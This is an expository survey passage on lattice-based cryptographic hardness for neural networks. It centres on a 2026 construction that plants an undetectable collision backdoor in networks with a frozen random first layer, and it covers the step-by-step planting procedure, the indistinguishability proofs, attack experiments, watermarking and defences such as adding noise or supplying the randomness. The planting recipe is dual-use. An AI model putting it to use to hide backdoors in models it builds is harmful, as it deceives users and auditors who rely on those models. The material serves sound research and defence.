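The proof must pack all $m$ coordinates of a lattice point into a single number, and it uses the Chinese remainder theorem to do this. It rounds the coordinates to fractions, with a different prime denominator for each. For the primes 3 and 5, the pair $(\tfrac13, \tfrac45)$ corresponds to the single fraction $\tfrac{4}{15}$. Multiplying by 5 and dropping the whole part recovers $\tfrac13$, and multiplying by 3 recovers $\tfrac45$. If a signed sum of these packed numbers is within about $1/P$ of a whole number, where $P$ is the product of all the primes, then the same signed sum in every coordinate is also close to a whole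 number.

The exponent 3 comes from the size of this product. In a lattice of dimension $m$, the best known algorithms take about $2^{\sqrt m}$ time to find vectors within a factor of about $2^{\sqrt m}$ of the shortest. The dimension therefore has to be slightly above $\log^2 n$ so that no known algorithm can solve the lattice problem in time polynomial in $n$. The primes are somewhat larger than $n$, so the product of $m$ of them is roughly $n^m$, or $2^{\log^3 n}$. This argument assumes that no lattice algorithm is much faster than the best known ones, which is a stronger assumption than the perceptron result needs.

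It is unknown whether the true exponent is $\log^2 n$, $\log^3 n$ or somewhere between. Before the reduction, the main evidence of hardness was an overlap gap that Gamarnik and Kızıldağ had found for exponents somewhat above $\sqrt{n \log n}$. The lattice result covers much more of the range, since $\log^3 n$ is far smaller for large $n$, and it is not limited to stable algorithms. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for the Number Partitioning Problem* (2025) adds hardness results for algorithms that compute their answers with low-degree polynomials. It also recounts that for random whole numbers of $M$ bits each, perfect splits typically exist when $M$ is below $n$ but not when it is above. In experiments, the problem became hard for typical algorithms at about the same point.

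### A hash function that preserves distances

A defender can benefit when adversarial inputs exist but are hard to find. A hash function compresses an input into a short fingerprint, and in most cryptographic hash functions, similar inputs have unrelated fingerprints. Bogdanov and colleagues instead build one whose fingerprints can be used to estimate the distance between two inputs, even if an attacker who knows the function chose them. For an input $x$, the function computes $Ax/\sqrt m$ and rounds each coordinate down to a multiple of a small fixed step to limit the output's length in bits.

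With overwhelming probability over the choice of $A$, no two inputs have fingerprints more than $4\sqrt{n/m}$ times as far apart as the inputs themselves. This upper limit holds even against unbounded attackers, because a random matrix almost never stretches any vector by a factor of more than about $\sqrt n + \sqrt m$. The lower limit holds only against efficient attackers. If contracting vectors are hard to find for a given $\kappa$, no efficient attacker can find two inputs whose fingerprints are less than $\kappa/2$ times as far apart as the inputs, although such pairs must exist because the function compresses. The distortion is the ratio of the two limits, $\frac{8}{\kappa}\sqrt{n/m}$.

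Suppose inputs have a million bits, $m$ is 20,000, and the problem is hard for $\kappa = 0.08$, just below the value the online algorithm reaches. The fingerprint then takes about 430,000 bits, and the distortion is about 700. This is only slightly better than knowing nothing about distance, because any two different inputs are between 1 and 1,000 apart. For inputs chosen independently of $A$, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives far better accuracy.

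The lattice assumption alone cannot support even this. It applies only for $\kappa$ below about $1/(B\sqrt n)$, where the distortion is more than $8Bn/\sqrt m$. Since $n$ is larger than $m$, this distortion always exceeds $B\sqrt n$, the largest possible distance between two inputs. The claim to preserve distances therefore depends on hardness close to the algorithmic threshold, where the overlap gap property is the only evidence of hardness.

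The lattice assumption supports collision resistance, meaning that no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. With $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $B = 1$, the function compresses 10,000 bits to about 2,200. As far as cryptographers know, collision resistance requires more than the existence of one-way functions.

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such a function could one day help with embeddings of text and images, where attackers have found inputs with different meanings but nearly the same embedding. This would require a first stage, which nobody has built, that turns differences in meaning into distances between integer vectors without creating its own collisions.

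## Deep networks with a random first layer

A random matrix can serve as the first layer of a classifier. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that collisions stay hard to find when trained layers follow the matrix, as long as those layers keep distances within certain bounds. They also showed that whoever draws the matrix can plant a secret vector $z$ such that $x$ and $x+z$ collide for every input $x$. Even an observer with unlimited computing time can hardly tell such a network from one without a planted vector.

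### Three constraints

The network computes $M(x) = g(Ax)$, where $A$ is the first layer and $g$ is everything after it. The theorem places one constraint each on $A$, $g$ and the inputs.

The first layer is an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of independent standard normal numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Training leaves $A$ fixed but can choose the later layers, $g$, based on $A$. The proof needs a fixed first layer because the lattice-based hardness results cover random Gaussian matrices, and training could turn $A$ into a matrix they do not cover. Bogdanov and colleagues defend this constraint by pointing to random feature learning, an established method that trains only the layers after a fixed random one. A random projection also reduces the number of weights while roughly preserving the distances between data points. The researchers assume normal entries mainly to simplify the analysis,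 and suspect that other compressing matrices would work too.

The rest of the network has to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances without limit. For some positive constants $\ell$ and $L$, and for all $u$ and $v$,

$$\ell\,\|u-v\| \;\le\; \|g(u)-g(v)\| \;\le\; L\,\|u-v\|.$$

The holder of the secret needs the upper bound so that a tiny difference after the first layer stays tiny. The hardness proof relies on the lower bound, because without it an attacker could look for collisions in the later layers.

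The leaky ReLU activation satisfies both bounds. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope $s$. With $s = 0.01$, a common choice, it shrinks the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of 100. The ordinary ReLU doesn't satisfy the lower bound because it turns every negative number into zero.

An attacker can exploit this flat part. Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets*, give an efficient algorithm that finds two inputs $x$ and $y$, with entries $1$ and $-1$, for which every coordinate of $Ax$ and $Ay$ is positive. The algorithm gives the inputs opposite signs on a first block of columns, so that they differ in a fixed share of their entries. On the remaining columns it gives both the same signs, chosen to raise the coordinates that lag behind. It works if $m/n$ is below some constant.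 The inputs $-x$ and $-y$ make every coordinate negative, so a first layer of ordinary ReLUs without biases outputs zero for both, and the whole network then gives both the same output.

A flat activation does not always make collisions easy to find. Benedetti and colleagues also study units that switch between $1$ and $-1$ at many random thresholds. With enough thresholds over a wide enough range, collisions between inputs that differ in a constant fraction of their entries have an overlap gap, so online algorithms almost never find such a collision. As with random projections, this result does not rule out other kinds of algorithm.

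The weight matrices in $g$ must satisfy the same two bounds. The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs sends some nonzero vector to zero, so its smallest factor is zero. The network may therefore never narrow after its first layer. If it has depth $d$ and every later matrix has condition number at most $\gamma$, the bounds multiply from layer to layer and give

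$$\frac{L}{\ell} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^{\,d-1}}{s^{\,d}}.$$

Bogdanov and colleagues cite many papers that limit how much a network can stretch distances, either to make it more robust or to improve its output. Those papers support the upper bound better than they support the lower one.

Finally, the inputs are integers between $-B$ and $B$, which rules out the perfect collisions from the kernel of $A$ described earlier. This is a minor restriction, because computers round all data to some precision.

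### From a network collision to a matrix collision

Suppose an efficient attacker receives the complete network and returns two different inputs with $\|M(x_1) - M(x_2)\| \le \delta$. The lower bound on $g$ gives

$$\|A(x_1 - x_2)\| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\ell}.$$

The vector $x_1 - x_2$ is nonzero, and its entries are integers between $-2B$ and $2B$. If $\delta \le \ell\,m^{-\varepsilon}$, every coordinate of $A(x_1 - x_2)$ has size at most $m^{-\varepsilon}$, so the attacker has solved the matrix problem described earlier. If the lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do this with more than negligible probability.

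The attacker takes a network as input, but the reduction starts with only a random matrix. So the reduction runs the training procedure on that matrix to obtain $g$, and gives the attacker the resulting network. Since training takes polynomial time, so does the whole reduction. The training data and method do not matter as long as $g$ satisfies its bounds.

Finding collisions is therefore hard on average for whole networks that people can train for useful tasks. Nobody has proved a comparable result for small-change adversarial examples in networks this close to ordinary ones.

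### Drawing the matrix and the secret together

A dishonest trainer changes only how the first layer is drawn. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a vector $z$ of $n$ random signs, each $1$ or $-1$.
2. For each row, draw a target $b$ from a normal distribution with variance $n$, restricted to values between $-\kappa\sqrt n$ and $\kappa\sqrt n$, where $\kappa$ is tiny.
3. Draw the row $a$ as $n$ independent standard normal numbers, conditioned on $a \cdot z = b$.

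The third step is easy to carry out. Draw an ordinary row $r$ and shift it along $z$:

$$a = r - \frac{r\cdot z - b}{n}\,z.$$

For example, let $z = (1,-1,-1,1)$, $r = (0.9, -0.4, 1.1, 0.2)$ and $b = 0.02$. Then $r \cdot z = 0.4$, so each entry moves by $0.38/4 = 0.095$, which gives $a = (0.805, -0.305, 1.195, 0.105)$ and $a \cdot z = 0.02$. The shift is smaller with more columns, typically about $1/\sqrt n$ per weight, or 0.001 for a million columns.

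The trainer could instead draw ordinary rows until one met the bound, but for $\kappa = 2^{-1000}$ that would take far too long.

To use the secret, its holder adds $z$ to any input. Since $A(x+z) = Ax + Az$, the first layer's output changes only by $Az$, and the network's output changes by at most

$$L\,\|Az\| \;\le\; L\,\kappa\sqrt{nm}.$$

### The density of the planted matrix

Planting favors matrices with many possible secrets, so the planted matrix does not have exactly the honest distribution, even though $z$ is random and the rows are Gaussian apart from one condition. In a one-row example with two entries, let a sign vector count as a solution if its product with the row is at most 0.1 in absolute value. The row $(0.05, 0.02)$ has four solutions, $(0.5, 0.45)$ has two and $(1, 0.3)$ has none. An honest row has 0.23 solutions on average, so planting makes the first row about 18 times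 as likely as an honest draw does and the second about 9 times as likely. It never produces the third.

In general, let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors $z$ for which every coordinate of $Az$ has size at most $\kappa\sqrt n$. By symmetry, each sign vector is a solution for an honest matrix with the same probability $p$. Once the procedure has chosen $z$, it draws from the honest density $\rho_0$, restricted to matrices that $z$ solves and divided by $p$. Averaging over all $2^n$ choices of $z$ gives the planted density:

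$$\rho_1(A) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_z \frac{\rho_0(A)\,\mathbf 1[z \text{ solves } A]}{p} = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{2^n p} = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}.$$

If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two distributions would be identical. Some cryptographic hash functions with this kind of secret have equal counts because of algebraic symmetry. A matrix of real numbers has no such symmetry, so Bogdanov and colleagues have to prove that $N(A)$ is nearly always close to its average.

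In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (2021), Perkins and Xu had already used this connection between planted matrices and the number of solutions to study when solutions exist.

### Counting pairs of solutions

Two measures of distance between distributions matter here. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any test can show between its probabilities of answering "planted" on the two kinds of matrix. The Rényi divergence $D_2$ is the logarithm of the average of $(\rho_1/\rho_0)^2$ over honest matrices. By the formula for the planted density,

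$$D_2 = \ln R, \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}, \qquad\text{and the total variation distance is at most } \sqrt{D_2/2}.$$

We need to show that $R$ is close to 1. $\mathbb E[N^2]$ is the expected number of ordered pairs of solutions, so it depends on the probability that two sign vectors $z$ and $z'$ are both solutions for the same matrix.

Let $\rho = z \cdot z'/n$ be their overlap. For a random row $a$, the numbers $a \cdot z/\sqrt n$ and $a \cdot z'/\sqrt n$ are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Each is at most $\kappa$ in size with the same probability $q$. Once we know the first number, the second follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A bell curve puts the most probability between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ when it is centered at zero, and even then the probability is at most $q/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The $m$ rows are independent, so apart from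 nearly parallel pairs,

$$R \;\lesssim\; \mathbb E\left[(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}\right] \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{m}{2n}.$$

The last step holds because $\rho$ is the average of $n$ random signs, so $\rho^2$ is $1/n$ on average.

Nearly parallel pairs need a separate bound, because the formula is infinite at $\rho = \pm1$. They are rare, and pairing each solution with itself and its negative adds only $2/\mathbb E[N]$ to $R$. This is negligible if the expected number of solutions, $2^n q^m$, is large. Since $q$ is about $0.8\kappa$, we can take $\kappa = C\,2^{-n/m}$ for a constant $C$ slightly above 1.25, which is almost at the existence threshold for sign vectors. The full theorem is

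$$R \;\le\; 1 + O\!\left(\frac mn \log\frac nm + e^{-\Omega(m)}\right),$$

where $\Omega(m)$ means at least a constant times $m$.

Nearly perpendicular pairs cause most of the variation in $N(A)$. Each such pair is only slightly correlated, but almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular.

For $n = 10^6$, $m = 1{,}000$ and $C = 2$, an honest matrix has about $10^{203}$ solutions on average. The leading term gives $R \approx 1.0005$ and a total variation distance of at most about 0.016. An observer who sees one matrix, honest or planted with equal probability, can therefore guess which it is at most 50.8 percent of the time. Unlimited computing time does not help, because an observer who listed all the solutions would find about as many for an honest matrix as for a planted one. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an honest matrix has no solution is at most $R - 1$, or about 0.05 percent.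 So almost every honest network also contains a vector like $z$, but nobody knows what that vector is.

The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that sums the squares of all the weights and nearly reaches the limit. Each planted row has almost no component along $z$, which removes one squared normal variable, with mean 1, from the sum. In the example, the sum for an honest matrix is about a billion, with a standard deviation of 45,000, and the sum for a planted one is 1,000 lower on average. On one network, the test gains less than one percentage point over random guessing. If a trainer planted a secret in every network, an auditor would need about 18,000 networks for the difference to reach three standard deviations.

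If $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the distance does not tend to zero. A weaker guarantee holds for the closely related case of matrices whose entries are random signs. Abbe, Li and Sly proved in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (2021) that, when solutions typically exist, an event's probability tends to zero for honest matrices if and only if it does for planted ones. This means no test can tell the two apart with error tending to zero, but some may do noticeably better than chance.

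### Why the planted network is as hard to attack

The reduction proved that honest networks are hard to attack. A planted network might be easier to attack, since the trainer built a special vector into it. A total variation distance of 0.016 does not rule this out, because an attacker could still succeed on 1.6 percent of planted networks and on no honest ones, which counts as a break in cryptography.

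The Rényi divergence closes this gap. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be an attacker's probabilities of finding a collision in honest and planted networks. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$p_1 = \mathbb E_{\rho_0}\!\left[\mathbf 1[\text{success}]\,\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\right] \le \sqrt{p_0\,R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_0 \ge \frac{p_1^2}{R}.$$

If an attacker broke one planted network in a million, it would also break at least about one honest network in a trillion. More generally, if $p_1$ is at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$, then $p_0$ is at least about $1/n^{2c}$. This is not negligible, so it contradicts the lattice assumption. The attacker therefore has only a negligible chance of recovering $z$ from the weights, or of finding any other collision as close as $\ell\,m^{-\varepsilon}$.

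The rest of the training is the same in both cases, so it cannot make the two kinds of network easier to tell apart. Planting therefore lowers the average accuracy by at most the total variation distance.

### How strong the backdoor is

The strength of the backdoor is $\delta_1/\delta_0$. Here $\delta_0$ is an output distance that the key holder can guarantee for every input, and $\delta_1$ is one that an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of reaching for any pair. The two halves of the proof give $\delta_0 = L\kappa\sqrt{nm}$ and $\delta_1 = \ell\,m^{-\varepsilon}$. With $\kappa$ near $2^{-n/m}$, the main theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues follows. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the strength is at least a constant times

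$$\frac{s^d}{\gamma^{\,d-1}}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}.$$

The theorem requires $m$ to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$, but more slowly than $n$ itself, and $B$ to be at most polynomial in $n$. Dividing each output distance by the distance between the inputs would change the strength by at most a factor proportional to $B\sqrt n$, which matters little when $2^{n/m}$ is very large.

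The table gives the strength for three networks, ignoring constants and the factor $m^{\varepsilon}$ and assuming perfectly conditioned weight matrices ($\gamma = 1$).

| Network | $2^{n/m}$ | Lost in later layers | $\sqrt{nm}$ | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n = 10^6$, $m = 1{,}000$, depth 20, slope 0.01 | $10^{301}$ | $10^{40}$ | $3 \times 10^4$ | about $10^{256}$ |
| $n = 10^6$, $m = 10{,}000$, depth 20, slope 0.01 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{40}$ | $10^5$ | none |
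| $n = 784$, $m = 256$, no loss in later layers | 8 | 1 | 448 | none |

The first network still has a guarantee even if its matrices are far from perfect. With $\gamma = 10$, the strength falls by a factor of $10^{19}$ to about $10^{237}$. Depth weakens the guarantee because each layer can lose a factor of 100, which is almost seven doublings. At this compression ratio, the guarantee disappears at about 148 layers. For a depth of 20, the first layer must compress its input at least about 150-fold.

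The loss of 100 per layer is a worst case in which every unit receives negative values from both inputs. An attacker can cause this in the first layer with the algorithm of Benedetti and colleagues, but nobody has shown how to do it in all 20 layers at once.

A corollary covers networks whose depth $d$ grows with $n$. If $m = \sqrt n$, $d = n^{1/4}$, the slope is at least 0.01, and $\gamma$ is at most $2^{n^{1/5}}$, then the strength is $2^{\Omega(m)}$. For a million inputs ($n = 10^6$), this allows about 32 layers with condition numbers up to roughly 59,000.

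Strengths this large require very precise weights. In the first network of the table, each coordinate of $Az$ has size at most about $10^{-298}$. Rounding each weight separately to a 32-bit number would raise the coordinates to about $10^{-5}$. To avoid this, the trainer would need about 1,000 bits per weight, or would have to choose roundings whose errors cancel. The proof allows the number of bits to grow polynomially with $n$.

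### The Fashion-MNIST network

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small network to show that a network can learn under their constraints. It turns the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image into an embedding. The first layer is a frozen matrix with 256 rows, and the later layers use leaky ReLUs with slope 0.01. During training, a penalty keeps the columns of each later matrix close to perpendicular and close to length 1, which keeps the condition numbers small. A linear classifier using the embeddings correctly classifies about 89 percent of test images, compared with at most about 84 percent for purely linear models.

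The demonstration adds a multiple of $z$ to an image because a change of one shade per pixel would be hard to see. It first makes the images grayer so that the altered pixels stay within the allowed range, and accuracy falls to about 86.5 percent.

The theorem guarantees nothing at this size, as the last row of the table shows. In an honest matrix with these dimensions, even the best sign vector gives an output $Az$ of length about 33. Without any key, changing one pixel by one shade moves the first layer's output by only the length of a single column, about 16. Dividing the output distance by the size of the change does not give the key an advantage either. By that measure, the best sign vector has a $\kappa$ of about 0.07, but kernel rounding reaches 0.008 because it can use entries up to 255.

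A trainer can still plant a much better vector than any that honest matrices contain. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the distance between colliding embeddings can be orders of magnitude smaller than between other images of the same class, depending on how undetectable the backdoor has to be. They leave calculating the total variation distance for particular networks to future work. A computationally unbounded observer could detect the planting by searching for $z$, because an honest matrix would almost never contain a vector as good.

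### What the attack experiments test

In a second set of experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a vector in matrices with 100 columns and tried to find an equally good one without the key. One attack picks the shortest column, and the other two are the online algorithm and kernel rounding runs compared earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues label the results as lengths of $Az$, but the numbers fit $\|Az\|/(\sqrt n\,\|z\|)$. On that scale, a vector chosen without looking at $A$ scores about 0.3 for 10 rows and 0.5 for 30. The last column of the table estimates the score of the best sign vector in an honest matrix, based on the expected number of solutions.

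| Rows $m$ | Planted vector | Shortest column | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding | Best sign vector in an honest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | about 0.0002 |
| 20 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | about 0.01 |
| 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | about 0.04 |

The planted vectors are hundreds of millions of times better than anything the attacks found, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly $10^9$. Honest matrices contain nothing close to them. For 10 rows, the expected number of sign vectors as good as the planted one is about $10^{-61}$. A planted vector only as good as the best one in an honest matrix would have beaten the online algorithm by a factor of about 125 for 10 rows, 9 for 20 and 4 for 30.

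The experiments therefore test the claim that efficient algorithms cannot find a planted vector even when it is far better than any natural one, which differs from the theorem's claim. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical guarantee fails for such small $\kappa$. They consider it plausible that only inefficient tests could tell the matrices apart, but leave the question open.

Lattice algorithms are the most serious threat to this claim, because a planted vector that good corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice. The squared length of a lattice vector is $\|x\|^2 + \|Ax\|^2/(\kappa^2 n)$, where $x$ is an integer vector. Bogdanov and colleagues tried LLL, a 1982 algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, on matrices with up to 50 columns and about a third as many rows. It failed to find the planted vector whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, which is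 $10^{-5}$ for $m = 15$ rows. Beyond 50 columns, they expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for every $\kappa$.

A standard estimate suggests that LLL should do better than this. For 100 columns, 30 rows and $\kappa = 10^{-9}$, which fits the last row of the table, the lattice has volume about $\kappa^{-m} = 10^{270}$. Without planting, its shortest vector would have length about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi e}}\cdot 10^{270/100} \approx 1{,}200,$$

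but the planted vector has length about 10.5. In practice, LLL finds vectors of length about $1.022^n$ times the $n$-th root of the volume, and $1.022^{100}$ is only about 9. With enough digits of precision, it should therefore find a vector more than a hundred times shorter than expected. Rounding errors are a limit of the software, since LLL can also run in exact arithmetic. The same estimate predicts success for 50 columns and $\kappa = 10^{-5}$, where the experiments reported failure, so somebody should repeat the test with higher precision.

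This attack does not contradict the theorem, because when $\kappa$ is near $2^{-n/m}$, the $n$-th root of the volume is only about 2, and $z$ is no shorter than many other vectors in the lattice.

Bogdanov and colleagues also ran a standard normality test on the rows of a planted matrix with 30 rows, and none looked suspicious. This is weak evidence that the planting is hidden, because the test measures skewness and tail weight after subtracting the mean. The planted vector $z$ in these experiments was all ones, so the visible trace of planting was that each row summed to almost exactly zero. Subtracting the mean removes that trace. The choice of $z$ does not affect the comparison with the other attacks, because they work equally well if one flips the signs of any columns.

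### Which networks and which harms

The theorem covers embeddings but not ordinary classifiers. A classifier for ten kinds of clothing outputs ten numbers, so one of its later layers has to narrow, and the lower bound on $g$ fails. The planted $z$ would still work, because it needs only the upper bound, but the proof would no longer show that collisions are hard to find for anyone who doesn't know $z$. The theorem also excludes networks with ordinary ReLUs or a trained first layer.

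According to Bogdanov and colleagues, two other constructions from 2026 plant backdoors in more practical image classifiers. One hides a sparse secret in the weights of a pre-trained model, and the other works in a network's internal representation. The evidence that these backdoors are hidden is only computational or experimental.

The 2022 construction with random Fourier features can also produce collisions. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a version in which the inner product of each weight vector with a secret $s$ is close to a whole number. Adding $s$ to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by nearly a whole number of full turns, so the features barely change. As in the 2022 construction, the backdoor is hidden only from efficient observers.

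The harm a planted $z$ can do is less clear. Adding $z$ once changes every pixel by one shade, and a good embedding should treat the two pictures as nearly the same anyway. Adding $50z$ produces visible noise that does not affect the network's output, but the noise always follows the same pattern. The holder of $z$ also cannot choose which picture a given one collides with, so a boot will not collide with a shirt unless the two pictures happen to differ by a multiple of $z$. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on facial recognition that changes the last layer to make two chosen people indistinguishable, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. That attack is clearly harmful, but there is no proof that it is undetectable.

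The paper was published at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. No critique or replication seems to have appeared by early December.

### Proving ownership and removing the secret

An honest trainer could use the same secret to prove ownership of the network. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone with black-box access can check it with two queries, one on the all-zero input and one on $z$. If the two outputs are close enough, the trainer must have known $z$ when drawing the matrix, since an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding such a vector afterwards.

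This proof works only once, because anyone who has seen $z$ can repeat it and use the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces others that one knows a secret without revealing it. They expect this one to be practical because the check is simple, although such proofs are often slow. It would show who drew the first layer, but someone else may have trained the rest of the network. If many developers built networks on one published matrix, whoever had planted a secret in it could claim them all.

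Anyone who can edit the weights can easily remove the secret. In the example with a million inputs and $m = 1{,}000$, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.001 to every first-layer weight changes the first layer's output by about 0.1 percent for a typical input. But it also adds a sum of a million small random terms to each coordinate of $Az$, and this sum has a typical size of $0.001 \cdot \sqrt{10^6} = 1$. The proof of hardness does not cover outputs that large, so the key holder no longer has a guaranteed advantage. With noise of about 2 percent, the secret is no better than what the online algorithm finds. A thief could use the same noise to erase the proof of ownership.

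A user can also prevent the trainer from planting this backdoor. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) describes a general defense in which an honest party supplies the randomness for training and the trainer proves cryptographically that it used this randomness correctly. Such proofs require a lot of computation for large models, but the user doesn't need one here because the first layer is frozen. The user can draw the random first-layer matrix, send it to the trainer, and check that the finished network contains the same matrix.

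## How well the cryptographic assumptions stand

Nearly all of these results depend on unproved assumptions, some much safer than others. One assumption is weaker than another if the other implies it, so a theorem that needs only the weaker one is harder to undermine. The table lists the assumptions roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | Results that use it |
|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signed inputs; the backdoor built from signatures; a task whose efficient robust classifier nobody can learn |
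| Some one-way functions take exponential time to invert | Signed inputs with very short signatures |
| Learning parity with noise is hard | The task in which the attacker's own changes make learning hard |
| Approximating shortest lattice vectors within polynomial factors is hard | Collisions in random projections and deep networks; the backdoor hidden in random Fourier features |
| The same problem is hard within subexponential factors, even in subexponential time | Number partitioning; sharper limits for perceptrons |
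| Program obfuscation is possible | White-box backdoors in language models and other networks |

The order is not strict, because nobody knows how to derive the hardness of learning parity with noise from that of lattice problems, or the reverse. The quadratic residuosity assumption, which the Blum-Blum-Shub task relies on, is missing because a large quantum computer could break it by factoring $N$.

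### The assumptions that do not involve lattices

One-way functions are the safest basis for these hardness results. The assumption that they exist can hold even if a particular candidate fails, since only one function has to be one-way. Leonid Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any function is. A practical candidate is the function that maps an AES key to the encryption of a fixed message. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in July 2026 an Anthropic model sped up an attack on seven rounds of AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack does not extend to the full cipher, which has ten rounds.

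The second assumption has become slightly less secure since the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If a function on $k$ bits can be computed with $s$ logic gates, then finding an input that gives a desired output reduces to solving a 3-SAT formula with about $k + s$ variables. The algorithm from Anthropic solves this formula in $2^{o(k+s)}$ steps. When $s$ is proportional to $k$, inverting the function therefore takes fewer than $2^{ck}$ steps for every fixed $c > 0$, once $k$ is large enough. A function that takes fully exponential time to invert must use more than a linear number of gates.

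Signing inputs with short signatures can work under a weaker assumption. If inverting the function takes only $2^{\sqrt k}$ steps, one can choose $k = (\log_2 n)^4$, so that an attacker needs $2^{(\log_2 n)^2} = n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which still grows faster than any polynomial. The signatures get longer, but their length remains a fixed power of $\log n$.

Learning parity with noise has resisted attack for decades, but the task built on it needs a version with few errors, because the task's robust classifier tolerates few flipped bits. Fewer errors make the problem easier. With $n$ unknowns and errors in about one of every $\sqrt n$ equations, a random choice of $n$ equations contains no error with probability about $e^{-\sqrt n}$. A learner who keeps trying succeeds after about $e^{\sqrt n}$ attempts, or $10^{43}$ for $n = 10{,}000$, which is still far from polynomial time. But no known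 theorem bases the hardness of the problem at such low error rates on the worst-case hardness of any problem.

Bogdanov and colleagues write that obfuscation is believed to exist under well-founded assumptions, but call it a heavy tool that remains far from practical. The leading constructions combine several assumptions, including one about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break. Obfuscation alone doesn't imply one-way functions. If P equaled NP, no one-way function would exist, but one could still obfuscate a program by replacing it with the smallest circuit that computes the same function. The backdoors that use obfuscation therefore have to assume one-way functions as well.

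### What worst-case hardness buys

The lattice assumptions require only that no efficient algorithm works for every lattice. The reduction described for random projections would turn any efficient algorithm that finds strong collisions in random matrices, even one that succeeds only occasionally, into one that works for every lattice.

This reduction protects against a common failure in cryptographic schemes, where the general problem is hard but the designer happens to draw instances from an easy family. Random Gaussian matrices cannot be such a family unless lattice problems are easy on every lattice. David Gamarnik had asked for this kind of reduction in his survey of the overlap gap property. According to Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, he wrote that it would be the most compelling evidence of hardness for perceptrons and similar problems.

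It also means that attacks on special lattices don't refute the assumption. Many lattices are easy. For example, $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ is a shortest vector in the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. To refute the assumption, an algorithm has to work on the hardest lattices too.

The evidence that problems on those lattices are hard is that people have tried to find fast algorithms for more than forty years without success. The reduction does not show that they are hard, and a proof that P differs from NP would not show it either. When the allowed approximation factor is above about $\sqrt m$ in $m$ dimensions, deciding whether a lattice has a short vector is in both NP and co-NP, so it cannot be NP-hard unless the two classes are equal.

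### What known lattice algorithms achieve

LLL, the algorithm tried on the planted matrices, shortens a basis by working on two neighboring vectors at a time. Its successor, BKZ, works on blocks of $k$ vectors, finding a shortest vector within each. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take exponentially longer. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponents, these methods find vectors within a factor of $2^{m/k}$ of the shortest in time $2^k$. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan note that despite extensive study, nobody has found a better trade-off.

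For $m = 10{,}000$, leaving out the logarithmic factors, the trade-off looks like this:

| Block size $k$ | Time | Approximation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | $2^{13}$ | $2^{770}$ |
| 100 | $2^{100}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| 750 | $2^{750}$ | $2^{13}$, about $m$ |

The trade-off determines which assumptions are plausible. With $k$ near $\log m$, the running time is polynomial, so factors around $2^{m/\log m}$ are easy to achieve and no one can base cryptography on them. A polynomial factor requires $k$ near $m/\log m$, where the running time is almost fully exponential. The polynomial-factor assumption requires only that the time be more than polynomial. It would still hold if a new algorithm cut the time in the last row from $2^{750}$ to $2^{100}$, as long as the time still grew like $2^{\sqrt m}$.

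The stronger assumption is close to the middle row, where the two exponents are equal. Under this assumption, approximating within a factor of $2^{m^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ takes more than $2^{m^{1/2-\varepsilon}}$ time. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the factor and the lower bound on time are both about $2^{40}$, while known methods need about $2^{250}$ time. The margin is smaller than for polynomial factors, and it shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does.

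Vafa and Vaikuntanathan use the stronger assumption to bring the hardness limit for perceptrons closer to what algorithms achieve. Their limit of $(m/n)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ requires hardness for polynomial factors of order $m^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$, which grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Under the stronger assumption, no efficient algorithm beats the known $\sqrt{m/n}$ by more than a fixed power of $\log(n/m)$. This result is sharper when $n/m$ is large enough, but for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that means above about $10^{18}$, even if the logarithm is raised only to the first power.

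### Claimed quantum algorithms for all lattices

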